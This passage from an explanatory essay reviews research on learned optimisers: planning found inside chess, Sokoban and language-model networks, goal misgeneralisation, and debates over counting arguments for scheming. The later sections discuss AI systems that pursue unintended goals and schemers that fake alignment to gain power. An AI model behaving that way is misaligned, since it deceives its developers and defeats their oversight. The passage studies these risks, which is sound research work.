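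Search can also be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up a lot of space, while a general method for solving mazes is short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver even when the training uses only one maze.

Other conditions favour stored habits. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so search would add nothing. Search takes time whenever the system runs, so a limit on running time favours answers worked out during training. A network with little memory has little room for the intermediate results of a search. Developers may also build a search into the program, which leaves the network less to gain by learning one.

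Training must also be able to reach a search procedure in small steps. If part of a search procedure works no better than none, gradient descent has no slope to follow towards the complete version. The same problem arises when a score rewards only the perfect string.

### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) proposed a more general approach. A selection theorem starts from what an environment rewards and derives features that successful agents must have. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to the idea, notes that the selection need not be biological, since researchers also keep some agent designs and discard others, and markets bankrupt some traders.

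A classic result about betting shows what such a theorem can establish. Suppose traders can repeatedly bet any share of their money, at even odds, on an event with a 60% chance. A trader who stakes 20% each time typically gets about 2% richer per bet, while one who stakes 50% typically gets about 3% poorer. In the long run, staking 20% makes wealth grow faster than staking any other fixed share, so the traders who do it end up with nearly all the money. They act as if they were maximising the average logarithm of their wealth.

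But a trader who always stakes a fifth out of habit does just as well as one who calculates that a fifth is the best stake. The theorem describes behaviour and does not show that anything inside the trader searches or pursues a goal. If the chance of winning changes from one bet to the next, the habit fails, and a successful trader needs some way to work out each stake from the odds. The internal process therefore matters when conditions vary, as in Hubinger and colleagues' model.

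Some theorems do constrain what is inside a system. *Some existing selection theorems* begins with the Gooder Regulator Theorem, which concerns a system that observes the world, stores a summary, and only later learns which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that still allows the best possible performance must preserve the probability of each relevant state of the world given the observation, which amounts to a model of the world.

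The theorem assumes the best possible performance and the smallest possible memory. Training guarantees neither, so a real network may do well with a rough model and a lot of unneeded information in memory. Having even a perfect model of the world is also not the same as having a goal. Older results in control theory show that a system with such a model can act optimally, but not that every successful system must plan with one. Selection theorems therefore make some internal structures more plausible, but researchers still have to examine networks to see which structures training has produced.

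### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, normally combines a neural network with a tree search that programmers wrote. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network on its own. It has 109 million weights and chooses a move after processing the position once. From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, because these seemed most likely to require looking ahead.

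They wanted to know whether Leela represents not only its immediate move but also the one it will make after the opponent's reply. They used three tests:

- **Swapping information.** They changed each position slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that Leela no longer favoured the right move. They then copied Leela's internal numbers for a single square from the altered position into its processing of the original. When they did this for the square where the later move would land, the effect in one middle layer was equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the one where the first move lands and the one they had altered, even the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.
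- **Cutting a connection.** One part of the network often carries information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set a single number in this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this had at least the effect of a drop from 50% to 18%.
- **Reading off the later move.** A simple formula, trained to predict the later move from Leela's internal numbers, was right 92% of the time. The same kind of formula reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

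Prediction alone would be weak evidence, since a network can contain information it never uses. The first two tests show that Leela uses this information, but not that it compares several lines of play, which is what search usually means. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela considers alternative lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

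Leela's training probably encouraged look-ahead, because the network learned to imitate the results of an earlier version's tree search, which already reflected the consequences of future moves. Leela is therefore better evidence that a network can learn to look ahead than that ordinary training tends to produce this ability.

Leela does not always play the move it finds, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would play if its processing stopped at each layer. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and another 8,648 in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead worked normally in the second group. Most of the right moves were sacrifices, and in 68% of cases Leela replaced the right move with a quiet one. When Sandmann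 and colleagues weakened its bias towards safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Leela's moves thus come from both look-ahead and habit, and habit sometimes overrides the right move.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game's rules or a search procedure.

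Bush and colleagues trained simple formulas to read the network's plans from its internal numbers. For each square, one formula predicted which direction the player would next step onto it from, and another predicted which direction, if any, the player would next push a box off it. Together the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one.

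To check whether the network follows these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long route, then altered the network's internal numbers to represent the long one. The player took the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28–34% after random alterations of similar size. Similar targeted alterations made the player push a box the long way round in 56–81% of levels, compared with 4–32% for random ones.

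Forcing the player to wait five steps before moving gave the network more time to process the level, and its plans became more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time when it began to form plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of that network's weights extend a planned route one square at a time. When the route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so the network can switch to another route.

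This is much closer to a learned optimiser than the chess result, because the network builds, revises and follows plans that its developers never supplied. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a separate objective that the network uses to rank whole plans, and the interventions do not identify one. The network's design also suits the task unusually well, because its memory is laid out like the board and it processes each position several times before moving. Bush and colleagues did find evidence of planning in another type of network and another game, but they regard it as an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

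### Planning in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could produce fluent text without preparing for later words. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found signs that one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does prepare for them. Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote a line comparing hunger to a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a differently worded line ending in "habit".

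This work covered a few examples in a single closed model. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. At the end of a couplet's first line, they shifted the model's internal numbers by the average difference between those for two rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight". This often changed the rhyme at the end of the second line and some of the words leading up to it. In another test, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and let the model finish what was left. In all the models, the original rhyme came back more often than chance would predict. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least a billion weights.

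Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a higher standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They require that a model's internal representation of a future word cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They gave Qwen3 models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and removing its representation of the coming word made "an" less likely.

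The same models planned little when they wrote couplets. Steering towards a new rhyme worked up to about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words leading up to the rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. Maar and colleagues' results may still be correct for these models, since a planned rhyme could influence a line slightly without organising it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how easily a test can overstate planning. In the largest models of three families, they could predict the coming rhyme from the internal numbers at the line break. They then replaced these numbers with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time, though this figure is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. Qwen and Llama models with up to 70 billion weights hardly ever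 switched. These models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, so the information at the line break had almost no effect on their choice of rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to lower the loss. During pretraining, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else wrote, so a poor prediction never affects what it has to predict next. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may create more pressure to plan.

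These experiments test for plans inside the network, but language models can also write out a plan and then follow it. So even if a small model does no hidden planning, a system built on a larger one might still be able to plan. This work also does not show that models plan towards goals their developers did not intend, since a model that prepares a rhyme is doing what the user asked for.

### Why the goal can differ

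Training selects systems by their behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward. They would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors or other red objects.

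Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in a simple video game in 2022. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made this much less common. The agent may have had only a habit of running right, so this kind of unintended behaviour does not require planning.

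Even when the intended goal earns slightly more reward, a simpler one may be easier to learn. Human evolution is the standard example. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people mostly care about things such as food, sex, friendship and their families. In the past, pursuing these usually led to surviving children. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much slower than disliking pain.

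Contraception allows sex without reproduction. People who use it plan ahead, often carefully, for goals that selection gave them only because those goals once led to more descendants. They understand how reproduction works, so ignorance doesn't explain why their goals differ from what selection favoured.

### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that evolution shaped the human brain only indirectly. Evolution selects genes, which specify some innate drives and rules for learning, and each brain then learns from its own experience. The human genome can hold about six billion bits, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so genes cannot set the connections one by one. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts each of a network's weights according to how the network behaves, so training resembles learning within a lifetime more than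 it resembles evolution.

On this view, contraception is poor evidence about AI. The human brain rewards sex, not the spread of genes, so someone who uses contraception is still pursuing what their brain has rewarded. When contraception appeared, evolution could correct the brain's goals only over many generations, but developers who notice that a network has learned the wrong goal can retrain it within days.

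Hubinger and colleagues had offered the human case only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch is possible. They noted that evolution works through the narrow channel of DNA, while deep learning selects weights directly. They also noted that early humans could not have learned about genes from anything they saw or heard. A language model, by contrast, reads a huge amount of text about what people want.

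There are several replies to Pope. Adjusting weights directly does not help training distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour, such as reaching doors and reaching red things. In reinforcement learning, one score may also cover thousands of tokens, so the correction of each step is less direct than it sounds. Learning within a lifetime also does not simply copy the brain's rewards into a person's goals. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they expect the reward to change what they want.

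Even if Pope's objection is right, the human case still proves that selection can produce planners with other goals, but it is a poor guide to how often training will do so. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a broader complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's prediction that AI systems will have preferences very different from ours. It argues that they support this prediction with an analogy to evolution instead of a theory that data could test. Experiments such as the one with the coin are more useful here, because researchers can change the training and see what the agent learns.

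### Counting possible goals

Another argument for expecting unintended goals does not depend on evolution. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form, in which a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues applied this to goals, arguing that if the training record fits many different goals, only one of which is intended, most learned optimisers that score well will have some other goal.

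In 2023, Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed a version of the argument that applies to scheming. A schemer is an AI system that pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, so there seem to be many more possible schemers than honest systems.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks cannot generalise. There are 10^1,000 ways to sort 1,000 new images of handwritten digits into ten classes, and nearly all of them get about 10% of the images right, so a count that treats them all as equally likely predicts about 10% accuracy. But Pakman and colleagues' networks reached 88% on new digits after training on only 600 images. This count does not include the effect of training, which strongly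 favours some of the solutions that fit the data.

A count also depends on how we divide the possibilities. In the maze with red doors, "doors" and "red things" are two goals, so the intended one seems to have a chance of one in two. If we split "red things" into red balls, red lamps and red walls, the chance falls to one in four, although the agent has not changed.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have goals separate from their behaviour. The Sokoban results weaken this point a little, since researchers could change what the agent did by changing its plan. But the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels gives no sign of a goal other than solving them.

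Defenders of the counting argument can reply that developers learned to avoid overfitting because they could detect it, by testing a network on new examples and changing the training if it failed. A schemer would behave well on such tests, so success against overfitting may not carry over to scheming. This is a good reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone, but it doesn't show that schemers are likely to arise.

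The blogger SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares these arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein because so few possible proteins work. That claim ignores cumulative selection. The comparison is only partly fair to the argument about goals, because selection can find a rare protein that scores better than the alternatives, but it can't favour an intended goal over other goals that earn the same reward.

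When several goals would earn the same training score, which one the system learns depends on the architecture, the data and the training method. As with the volume hypothesis, counting the alternatives does not show which goal these favour. It may not be the intended one, as the agent that ran past the coin showed. Developers can sometimes distinguish between the goals by adding training examples in which they require different actions, but they first have to think of the unintended goal.
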